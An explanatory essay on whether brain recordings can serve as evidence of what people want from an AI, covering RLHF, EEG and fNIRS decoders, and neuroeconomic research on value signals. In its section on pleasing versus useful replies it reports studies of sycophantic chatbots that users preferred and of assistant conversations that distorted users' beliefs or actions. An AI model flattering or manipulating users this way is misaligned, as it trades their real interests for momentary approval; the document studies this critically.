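# Are Brain Signals Legitimate Evidence of What a Person Wants from an AI?

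## What would it mean for a brain signal to show what someone wants?

Developers of AI systems learn what people want mostly by asking them to rate replies and by seeing which of two answers they pick. They then train the system to produce more of what people preferred. Since the late 1990s, researchers in neuroeconomics have studied how the brain weighs options. A few engineering groups now combine the two approaches by recording brain activity while a person watches or uses an AI system and treating the recording as feedback. Such a recording can give a wrong picture of what a person wants, and it can also reveal something she never meant to disclose.

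Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to comment on her cover letter, and it offers two replies. Reply A lists three faults in the letter and suggests fixes. Reply B calls the letter strong and changes a few words. She clicks A and, when asked, says A is better. She is also wearing a headset that records her brain activity, and a decoder (a statistical model that turns such recordings into an estimate) gives B a more positive score.

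Several explanations fit these facts, and we can't tell from the score alone which is right. She may have enjoyed the praise in B and still think A is more useful. She may want B but have clicked A because it looked like the responsible choice. Perhaps B surprised her or was easier to read, and the decoder scored surprise or ease as liking. Or the decoder may just have been wrong.

### Preference and the evidence for it

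A preference is a person's ranking of one option as better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. A strong brain response while the woman reads B is therefore evidence of her preference only when compared with her response to A on the same scale. Reading order, text length or fatigue may shift that scale between the two readings.

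Scholars disagree about what the ranking consists of. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that view the woman prefers A because she chose A, and a brain recording could at most help predict her next choice. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind, so her click, her words and her brain activity are all indirect signs of it. The philosopher Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four meanings in ordinary use. To prefer something can mean to enjoy it more, to judge it better, to choose it, or to favour it in the sense of giving it an advantage, as a hiring policy might. The woman can enjoy B more while judging A better and choosing A, without contradicting herself.

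Evidence about preferences comes from statements, choices or brain signals, and each has a known weakness. People can state a preference without having to act on it. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons, found that the amounts people said they would pay averaged 3.2 times what they actually paid, though estimates of this gap vary widely.

Revealed preferences, the ones that a person's choices imply, partly reflect habit and weak will. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has been limiting his snacking by buying only small bags of Doritos. Because he finishes them, the pantry orders bigger bags, which serves him badly even though it predicted his eating correctly.

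Interpreting brain signals requires a model of how they relate to mental states. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar, where a submarine commander has only the return times of sound waves and needs the physics of sound in water to turn them into distances. The comparison suits brain recordings even better, although the theory linking a voltage at the scalp to wanting something is not settled, unlike the physics of sonar.

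Some psychologists hold that people often construct a preference only when asked for it, and that the wording and setting of the question partly shape it. If the woman had no preference between A and B until she had to choose, there was no earlier preference for the headset to detect.

### A pleasing reply, a good letter, a considered goal

Even with a settled definition, "what she wants from the AI" covers at least three things: output that pleases her now, success at the task she set, and behaviour that fits the goals she would endorse on reflection. Reply B would probably please her more, while reply A would probably produce the better letter. On reflection, she may have a different goal, such as learning to write such letters without help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a standard account of "ideally considered" preferences as the ones a person would have "with full pertinent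 information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". It adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be.

These wants can differ in practice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice. In a separate three-week experiment by the same team, users of an affirming chatbot, the type most people had chosen in the first study, ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users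 of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

Timing matters too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied user ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got more thumbs-up than average. But approval was well below average when the transcript showed that users had already acted on Claude's words against their own values, often with regret. These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, a thumbs-up given while the user feels good about a conversation seems to be poor evidence of what they will endorse later.

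A brain response recorded during the same few seconds has the same limitation. Even an excellent measure of the woman's pleasure in reading B would be weak evidence of whether the letter will get her an interview, and weaker evidence of whether she wants an assistant that flatters her. More data of the same kind would not help. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) notes that behavioural economists separate "normative" preferences from merely "behavioral" ones, and argues that telling them apart requires a judgement about human flourishing and authenticity that the preference data do not contain.

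### How a comparison trains an AI

Much of the practical interest in brain signals comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that can already write fluent text:

1. The model produces two or more replies to the same prompt.
2. People compare the replies and mark the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, direct scores tend to be inconsistent.
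3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score replies so that its scores reproduce the human comparisons.
4. They train the original model to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

The third step rests on a short formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, then

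P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible. A common variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant from the comparisons directly, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes. Developers now also train on synthetic data that they generate from written specifications of good behaviour, but Sharma and colleagues report that human feedback remains central.

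The calculation is the same wherever a comparison comes from. Using the woman's click raises A's score relative to B's, while using the decoder's output raises B's score relative to A's. If the decoder's output is used for many users with the same pattern, the assistant learns to praise cover letters.

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) lists three ways to use a brain signal in training besides replacing the click. Engineers can add the signal to the reward for an action, to the running estimate of how much reward an action will bring in the long run, or to the priority that an example gets during training. A system can also use the signal without being trained on it, to determine whether to try again. Implicit feedback can also come from sources other than the brain, so a headset has to outperform those sources as well as the click. Chang,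 Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while 59 people read chatbot replies, and used the data to raise the accuracy of a reward model from 55% to 64%.

### Recording a brain and decoding the recording

Four recording methods recur in this research, and they differ enough that a result from one may not carry over to another.

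| Method | What it measures | Speed | Where people can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain | Seconds | Lying still inside a large scanner |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp, with poor spatial detail | Milliseconds | In a laboratory cap or a wearable headset; movement adds noise |
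| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood changes near the brain's surface, by means of light | Seconds | Sitting at a desk in a headband; tolerates some movement |
| Implanted electrodes | Electrical activity of single neurons or small groups at a few sites | Milliseconds or faster | Almost only in patients who have had brain surgery for medical reasons |

The woman with the cover letter can't use fMRI or an implant, which leaves EEG and fNIRS. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the blood response fNIRS detects lags by five to seven seconds. By then she may have read two more sentences. EEG is fast enough to follow her reading but shows only roughly which part of the brain is active.

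Neither device outputs "she likes B". To produce that output, researchers collect many segments of recording, label each with the right answer, and use a learning algorithm to adjust the decoder until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on segments they held back. These labels determine what the output means, so it matters where the labels came from.

The nearest real case to the two replies is a study by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. Ten people in EEG caps looked at AI-generated images and pressed "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". They rated each image twice in quick succession, and the researchers discarded the trials where the two ratings differed, reasoning that an undecided person does not produce a clear signal. The best decoder matched 80.68% of the remaining ratings, which came from people who had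 made up their minds. A woman torn between useful criticism and pleasant praise may be the sort of case the researchers discarded.

A decoder that matches people's ratings about 81% of the time will contradict them about 19% of the time, even if every rating reflects exactly what the person wants. If the headset in the example uses a decoder of this kind, its score for B is weak grounds for doubting her click. Still, if the errors in people's clicks are random, a decoder trained on thousands of clicks can average them out, and may be right when a single click is wrong. A bias shared by all the clicks would remain, and to detect it researchers would need better labels, such as what people think of the same two replies a week later.

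Santaniello and colleagues labelled each moment of brain data by how well a software agent was acting, regardless of what the participant wanted. Twenty-five people wore an fNIRS headband while they watched or steered the agent in a robot-arm task and two simple games. The researchers scored the agent by comparing its actions with those of ten near-optimal policies. If someone enjoyed watching the lander crash in one of the games, the experiment would count an estimate that reflected her enjoyment as an error. A decoder trained this way estimates the agent's success at the task, which indicates what the person wants only if she shares the task's goal. The decoder also worked less well on people it had not been tuned for, and fine-tuning it on a small sample of a participant's own data improved its average score for telling good play from bad by 17%.

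### Reliability, authority and permission

Three separate tests apply to the score for B: whether the signal tracks what the person wants (reliability), whether it should count when the sources conflict (authority), and whether the recording was rightly obtained and used (permission).

Suppose the decoder detects pleasure very accurately and correctly shows that the woman enjoyed B more. She asked for help getting a job, so her enjoyment gives the assistant little reason to overrule her when she picks A. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, raises the same problem about choices. He finds it unclear why revealed preferences should have "weight or authority" over what an AI does, given how often people choose badly. Using a brain signal instead does not resolve that doubt. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that an assistant should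 follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would have to agree on. On that view, neither the woman's click nor her brain signal settles how the assistant should review a cover letter.

Suppose the person cannot click or speak. Zhang and colleagues have in mind people with motor neuron disease, who may have clear preferences but few ways to express them. The case for counting a brain signal as evidence is strong here because so little else is available. But all ten participants in the experiment were healthy, so we don't know how reliably the decoder would work for patients.

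Permission can be missing even when the decoder is accurate and the woman would gladly let it guide the assistant. Suppose she bought the headset for meditation, and its maker passed the recordings to an AI company without telling her. The company would have learned something true about her that it had no right to learn. Her signature on a consent form would make the recording legitimate to collect, but it wouldn't make it more accurate. A person may also let a laboratory record her brain but refuse to let it share the result. Santaniello and colleagues left two participants out of their analysis and list refusal to release neural data among their reasons.

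## Does the brain contain a signal for how much we want something?

Subjective value is one label a decoder could learn from. It is how much an option is worth to a particular person at a particular moment, and neuroeconomists have studied it for more than two decades. They estimate it from what people bid or choose, then look for brain activity that rises with it. They have repeatedly found such activity in much the same places, but still disagree about whether it represents value or something that usually accompanies value.

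### How researchers find a value signal

Researchers first have to put a number on how much someone wants something. Hypothetical questions produce inflated answers, so many laboratories use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, in which participants do best by bidding honestly. *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) explains the rules. Suppose a snack is worth $2 to a participant and she bids that amount. A computer then draws a random price. If the price is $1.50, she gets the snack and pays $1.50. If it is $2.50, she gets nothing and pays nothing. Because her bid determines whether she buys but not what she pays, she does best to bid exactly what the snack is worth to her. If she bid $1, she would miss the chance to buy it for $1.50, and if she bid $3, she might have to buy it for $2.50.

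Researchers also scan her brain while she looks at many goods, one at a time. For each small block of the brain image they fit an equation of roughly this form:

activity = b₀ + b₁ × (subjective value) + other terms + noise.

If b₁ is reliably above zero across participants, activity in that block rises with value. The other terms should account for anything else that changes from trial to trial, such as head movement.

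A typical study has about 20 participants, so much of the case rests on pooled results. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants and tested whether the activity peaks they reported were closer together than expected by chance. The two areas that stood out were the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), in the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, and the ventral striatum, deep in the brain. Of the 200 studies that found activity rising with value somewhere in the brain, 112 had a peak in the vmPFC and 61 had one in the ventral striatum. Of the 77 studies that found activity falling with value, only 12 and 4 did, respectively. Bartra and colleagues call the two areas a "valuation system". A second meta-analysis from about the same time, by Clithero and Rangel, also pointed to a core valuation system, according to the review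 *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024).

A meta-analysis of this kind measures how well studies agree on the location of brain activity. It doesn't estimate how strongly that activity follows value, which anyone building a decoder would need to know. Another problem, raised by Newton-Fenner and colleagues, is that Bartra's team searched for papers on "fMRI" and "reward", and receiving a reward involves pleasant feedback and attractive pictures as well as worth. When Newton-Fenner's team pooled only the 24 studies that used the auction, with 731 participants, it still found both areas, along with the right anterior insula and two regions at the side of the frontal lobe.

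Someone reading a chatbot's reply isn't bidding for anything, so it matters whether the signal appears when people aren't making a choice. Several experiments have found that it does, even when people are judging something unrelated to value. But Newton-Fenner and colleagues also list a 2015 experiment in which activity in the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex followed value when people made purchases but not when they made perceptual judgements about the same kind of goods. Only the posterior cingulate cortex, further back in the brain, followed value in both tasks.

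### One scale for food, money and faces

According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain compares unlike options, such as a sandwich and a cinema ticket, by placing them all on a single scale. Bartra and colleagues tested part of this idea by analyzing 82 studies of money separately from 33 studies of rewards that people consumed or experienced in the scanner, such as juice, music and attractive faces. The two sets produced overlapping clusters in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum. In an individual experiment, Chib and colleagues also found one part of the vmPFC that followed willingness to pay for money, trinkets and snacks. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which doubts that people have a common currency of value, reports that the back of the vmPFC tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at an attractive face.

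Two goods could activate the same block of an fMRI image without activating the same neurons, because each block contains many thousands of them. A common currency would also require a snack and a song of equal worth to produce equal activity. *Value signals guiding choices for cannabis versus non-drug rewards* (2025) reports a result that fits badly with this requirement. People who used cannabis almost daily valued three puffs at $1.46 on average and three snacks at $1.34. Activity in their vmPFC and ventral striatum followed the value of cannabis, but the researchers found no such signal for snacks. The experiment may only have been too small to detect one. Still, a developer couldn't assume that a decoder trained on snacks would work for cover letters.

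### What single neurons do

Recordings from individual neurons in monkeys provide finer evidence. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported on monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts while electrodes recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that overlaps with the vmPFC. Varying the amounts let them work out an exchange rate. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, give a version of the calculation. If q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, then, leaving out a term for the order of the offers,

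P(monkey chooses B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B/q_A)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets equals zero, which happens when q_B/q_A = exp(−a₀/a₁). With a₀ = −3.3 and a₁ = 3, that ratio is about 3, so one drop of A is worth three drops of B. The size of a₁ shows how consistent the monkey is. When a₁ is large, a small improvement in the offer is enough to switch its choice.

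Once researchers have the exchange rate, they can express the value of every offer in the same units and look for neurons whose activity varies with that value. Ballesta and colleagues describe three groups of neurons. "Offer value" cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen value" cells track the value of whichever offer the monkey picks, and "chosen juice" cells indicate which juice it picked. The first group could supply the input to a decision, and the other two reflect its outcome. None of the groups depends on whether a juice appears on the left or the right, so they are unlikely to be just preparing a movement.

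A further study by the same pair suggested that some of these cells respond to a good in the same way whatever else is on offer. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007), such a code would help to explain why someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon also prefers lobster to salmon. However, *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that when the range of available values is wider, the firing of offer value cells rises less with each extra unit of value. The monkeys' preferences didn't change with the range, so some later stage of the circuit must correct for this. A decoder would have to make the same correction, because a firing rate that corresponds to one drop in a session of small offers could correspond to five in a session of large ones.

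People show something similar. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023) recorded from electrodes in epilepsy patients who bid for snacks. Activity at many sites, including some in the orbitofrontal cortex, rose with the bid, while at other orbitofrontal sites it also depended on the value of earlier snacks. But findings in monkeys don't always hold in people. Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues scanned macaques for *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making* (2017) and found that vmPFC activity tracked the value of choices, as in humans, but in the opposite direction.

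### Changing the brain to change the choice

Correlations don't establish whether this activity contributes to choice. Ballesta and colleagues tested that by passing small currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys. In earlier experiments in the same laboratory, currents of 25 microamps or more had biased the monkeys' choices as if the offers had changed in value. This time the researchers used 5 to 15 microamps and showed the two offers one after the other, so that the monkey could compare them only when the second appeared. Current during the second offer made choices less consistent without changing the exchange rate between the juices. Current during the first offer had no such effect. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to take part in comparing values as well as representing them.

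Evidence also comes from people with brain damage. Earlier studies had found that people with damage to the ventromedial part of the frontal lobe more often chose in circles, taking A over B, B over C and then C over A. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested whether such people's preferences were incoherent or only changeable. They had 13 patients choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, with 15 repetitions of each of the main pairs. A patient whose preferences were truly circular would reliably pick C over A, but none of the 39 tests on these patients showed that. Their choices fitted an ordinary ranking that shifted from moment to moment more than healthy people's rankings did. The patients made circular choices 9.9% of the time, against 5.7% for healthy people, but patients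 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe reached 9.1%, so the effect may not be specific to the supposed value area.

So people can rank options without an intact vmPFC, though less steadily. Experiments on rodents have had mixed results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) found that switching off the medial orbitofrontal cortex in rats left their choices unaffected (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*), as had an earlier experiment on the lateral part. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats did need the ventrolateral part, along with a region of the striatum. When researchers switched off the orbitofrontal cortex in mice, the mice fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice. These animals could still choose, seemingly by some other route that a recording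 from the value area would have missed.

### Reward prediction error

Some activity that looks like a response to value is a response to surprise. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical messenger important for learning and motivation. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned that a signal meant juice was coming, the neurons fired at the signal and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped. The pattern matches a quantity from learning theory called the reward prediction error, which in its simplest form is

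δ = r − V,

where r is the reward received and V is the reward expected. The learner then adjusts its expectation by a fraction α of the error, so that the new V equals V + αδ.

Suppose a user has come to expect replies worth 9 out of 10 from one AI assistant and gets a reply worth 9, so the prediction error is zero. She has learned to expect 2 from a second assistant, and it gives her a reply worth 5, for an error of +3. Someone who read the error as a measure of quality would conclude that the second assistant had done better. If α is 0.5, her expectation of the second assistant rises to 3.5, and the next reply worth 5 produces an error of only 1.5, half the previous error for an equally good reply.

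The problem is most serious in the ventral striatum, which receives many dopamine fibres. Newton-Fenner and colleagues include a 2008 experiment by Hare and colleagues that separated value from prediction error. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex followed the value of the goods, whereas activity in the ventral striatum followed prediction errors. Most studies don't separate the two. Bartra and colleagues considered sorting outcomes by whether they beat participants' expectations. Few of the original studies had measured expectations, so Bartra and colleagues instead sorted outcomes by whether they were better than receiving nothing. Some of the clustering they found in the striatum may therefore reflect surprise.

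### The case that the brain does not compute value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that neural activity correlates with value but doubt that any neurons represent it. They define value strictly, as a single number assigned to each option before any comparison, on a scale that covers all kinds of goods. They argue that people and animals can choose well without such a number. For example, someone looking for an apartment can compare the rents first and consider the neighbourhoods only if the rents are close. In laboratory tasks that let people decide which information to uncover, they likewise tend to check one attribute across all the options before moving to the next.

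An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv describe a learning method called actor-critic, which some neuroscientists think the brain uses. The "critic" learns how good a situation is overall and computes prediction errors. The "actor" uses those errors to make some actions more likely and others less. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal always earns the maximum, but those numbers don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. A decoder that read these tendencies would predict every choice correctly but be wrong about how good the other options were.

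They cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues as a sign that people learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When later asked to choose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair, they tended to choose the latter, even though it never won. That choice makes no sense if they had stored a value for each option, but it does if they had learned to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other.

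Hayden and Niv's deepest objection is that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value, including attention and the tendency to repeat an action. They would find two tests more convincing. In the first, neurons should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together much as they do to one offer of 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this. In the second, researchers would change what an animal prefers without changing what the options are worth, for instance by drawing its attention to one of them, and the value signal should not change. They report that activity in supposed value areas has so far changed with the preference.

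Defenders of value can answer parts of this critique. In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) replied to a paper by Hayden and Steven Piantadosi, which proposed that choosers look only at the attribute that varies most. He argued that this rule works for amounts and probabilities, but that apple flavour is neither larger nor smaller than orange flavour, so a chooser can't calculate how much flavour varies without first deciding what each one is worth. His objection applies to that rule but not to actor-critic learning, which doesn't require comparing flavours.

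A later experiment comes closer to meeting the second test. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) found that monkeys' choices depended on the order in which juices appeared, although the neural signals for the value of each juice did not. The bias must have entered after valuation, and the monkeys sometimes took the option with the lower value according to their neural signals. This is the kind of gap between value and choice that Hayden and Niv asked for. But neurons that recorded only the type and amount of juice would also have been unaffected by the order, so the result doesn't rule out Hayden and Niv's explanation.

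Research since then has added evidence on both sides. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) showed monkeys each attribute of an option separately and tracked where they looked. Orbitofrontal neurons encoded the value of the attribute in view, independently of the option's other attributes. On the other side, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports that all 20 artificial networks trained on choice tasks developed units for offer value and chosen value like those in monkeys. Both sides may be right about different people. In *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024) found that some participants compared whole options while others compared attributes, and that activity in the striatum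 matched whichever strategy best explained the person's choices. A systematic review from August 2026, *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, lists whether choice always requires an integrated value as an unresolved question.

Even if Hayden and Niv are right, it may still be possible to read preferences from the brain. A preference is a ranking, and a neural code that only compares the options at hand still contains a ranking of them. Their argument casts doubt on the idea that a decoder could read how much someone wants one thing by itself, then compare the result with a reading from another day or another task.

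### What else makes the signal rise

Even if the signal reflects value, it reflects other things too. The best evidence comes from *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019), which separated how much people like an option from how well it fits their instructions. In ordinary studies the two coincide because participants choose their favourite. In this experiment, thirty people rated consumer goods from 0 to 10, then saw sets of four in the scanner and chose the best item in some blocks and the worst in others.

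Activity in the valuation system rose with how well the chosen item fitted the instruction compared with the other three. In the "choose worst" blocks, this meant more activity the more clearly the chosen item was the worst, whereas a system that simply measured liking should have been less active when people picked something they disliked. The researchers found no sign, in the valuation system or elsewhere, of activity that followed how much more people liked the chosen item than the rest. Activity did rise with how much people liked the four items overall, whatever the instruction, but that can't be used to work out which item a person prefers. An AI developer who asked a tester to flag the worse of two replies could easily record a strong "value" response to the reply the tester disliked.

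Confidence is hard to separate from fit with the task, because people feel more confident when one option stands out. Frömer and colleagues note that ease and confidence are themselves pleasant. A 2013 study that Newton-Fenner's team included found that vmPFC activity reflected people's confidence in a choice as well as the difference in value between the options. *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* (Frömer, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) extends the criticism.

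Salience is how strongly something stands out or matters, whether good or bad. Winning $50 and losing $50 are both salient. Bartra and colleagues found that activity in the anterior insula rose with both larger rewards and larger penalties, which suggests a U-shaped response. Parts of the striatum also showed this pattern, but the vmPFC didn't. In 9 of 11 studies of people waiting for a chance to win money or avoid losing it, activity at the same spot in the striatum was higher for the worse prospects. Later experiments differ on the details. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) found signals for both value and salience in the ventral striatum. *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* (2026) found that the ventral striatum responded overwhelmingly to gains, while the caudate nucleus, another part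 of the striatum, responded to salience.

Attention also changes the signal. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* (Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment that slowed choices down enough for fMRI to follow them. Twenty people chose between two lotteries with snacks as prizes. Every few seconds they saw one random snack from each lottery, and they could watch as many draws as they liked before choosing. The researchers expected vmPFC activity to rise with the difference in value between the two snacks on screen, but the positive correlation they found was not statistically significant. Unexpectedly, vmPFC activity fell as the evidence from earlier draws built up in favour of either lottery. Two other frontal regions tracked the accumulated evidence more consistently, and in one of them the signal was stronger when people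 looked longer at a lottery. The experiment measured differences between two options, so it doesn't contradict earlier findings about how much people like a single snack, but it does show that the vmPFC is an unreliable guide to how a decision is progressing.

Wanting something and enjoying it also come apart in the brain, which raises a separate question about which of the two should count.

### Reasoning backwards from activity to value

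The studies above start from a known value and look for matching brain activity. A device that reads wants has to infer value from activity, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. The psychologist Russell Poldrack is known for warning how easily this goes wrong. The vmPFC is active when people value things, but *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) notes that it is also active when they think about themselves, make moral judgements or plan for the future. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017) measured part of this overlap in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*. Across 466 experiments, the regions whose activity tracks subjective value shared a central part of the vmPFC with the default mode network, a set of regions that is most active when people have no task to do.

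Bayes' rule shows what the inference requires. Let V mean that the person is weighing how much she wants something, and A that her vmPFC is active. Then

P(V given A) = P(A given V) × P(V) / [P(A given V) × P(V) + P(A given not V) × P(not V)].

Suppose the woman with the cover letter reads AI replies inside a scanner for 1,000 moments. In 300 of them she is weighing how much she wants a reply, and in the other 700 she is thinking about her career, planning the interview or just reading. We can estimate P(A given V), the chance that the vmPFC is active when she is weighing what she wants, from Bartra and colleagues. Of the 27 studies they covered that looked at the moment of decision, 22 (81%) reported vmPFC activity that rose with value. That is a rate across studies, and it is probably too high for a single moment in one brain. Suppose also that the region is active in 40% of the other moments.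 Then it will be active in 243 of the 300 moments when she is weighing what she wants and in 280 of the other 700. When the scanner shows activity, the chance that she is weighing what she wants is 243 out of 523, or 46%.

That is higher than the 30% we started with, but still below 50%. If the region were active in only 10% of the other moments, the probability would be 78%. So the inference depends heavily on how rarely the region is active for other reasons, and most value experiments don't measure that. To avoid this mistake, Bartra and colleagues left out a finding about faces. The original researchers had inferred from activity in the ventral striatum that a face was rewarding, which assumed the link that the meta-analysis was meant to test.

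A decoder trained on patterns across many regions can do better than one that relies on a single region. Its makers can measure how often it gives false alarms, but only for the situations in their test data. If those data include nobody being surprised by something they disliked, the makers can't know how often the decoder mistakes surprise for liking.

All this assumes that researchers agree on where the activity is. In a study published in 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested that assumption by giving 70 teams the same fMRI recordings of 108 people who had accepted or refused gambles, and asking each team to test the same nine hypotheses. Several concerned the valuation system, such as whether vmPFC activity rises with the amount a person could win. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis 84% of teams reported a significant effect, and for three others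 only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% of teams reported one, so what a reader concluded would have depended on which team's analysis they read.

The teams disagreed partly because they set different thresholds and drew the regions differently. Some teams with similar brain maps gave opposite answers, and when the organisers combined the maps, they found considerable agreement about which areas were active. The recordings did contain a shared signal, but the yes-or-no result of any one analysis was not a reliable way to detect it. Researchers who build decoders can avoid some of this problem by fixing every step of the analysis in advance and then testing the decoder on choices that weren't used to build it.

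## Can brain activity predict a person's choices better than their words do?

So far, brain activity has not predicted individuals' choices better than their own words. Researchers can use brain recordings to predict what someone will choose somewhat better than by guessing. But in direct comparisons, people's own answers have predicted their choices much better, and adding the recordings to those answers has helped only slightly, if at all. However, the brain activity of a few dozen people has sometimes predicted the behavior of a whole market better than those same people's choices did.

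Besides real choices that played no part in building the decoder, a fair test needs two baselines. One is guessing, which gets a choice between two options right half the time. The other is asking the person, which costs almost nothing. For an AI developer who can ask a user which reply she prefers, the figure that matters is

added value = accuracy with answers and recording together − accuracy with answers alone.

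Many researchers report only how far their decoder beat guessing, which doesn't settle whether it was worth using.

### Predicting surprise choices

Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tested whether brain activity recorded when people have nothing to decide predicts their later choices. Participants who hadn't eaten for four hours lay in an fMRI scanner and looked at photographs of 100 snacks, three times each. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack at the end, but not that they would be choosing between snacks. After the scan, the researchers showed them 50 pairs of snacks, with no snack repeated, and asked them to pick one from each pair.

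For each of 17 people, the researchers fitted a model to 48 of the pairs and used it to predict the choices in the other two, repeating this until they had a prediction for all 50. The model used the difference between the brain's responses to the two snacks at about 45,000 points. Since 48 choices are far too few to estimate 45,000 weights, they used LASSO, a statistical method that sets most weights to zero and keeps only the points that help most with prediction.

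The predictions were right 61.3% of the time on average. For nine of the 17 people, the models did significantly better than guessing, averaging 68.2%. The average for the other eight works out at about 54%, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the method didn't work at all for those people.

The 68.2% figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because it covers only the people for whom the results came out well. If a model's true accuracy is 61%, its score on 50 choices could fall anywhere between about 47% and 75% by chance. The actual scores ranged from 44% to 76%, so some of the difference between people may be chance. A developer would still have to collect real choices from each new user to find out whether the method worked for that person.

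The result still shows that brain responses to snacks carry information about later choices. Where the models worked, people picked a snack about 8 percentage points more often when its predicted chance of being picked rose by 10 points. But the information didn't come only from the valuation system. Accuracy fell when the researchers restricted the models to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum. They suggest that other regions help because attention and arousal also rise with value. A correct prediction therefore doesn't prove that the model found a value signal.

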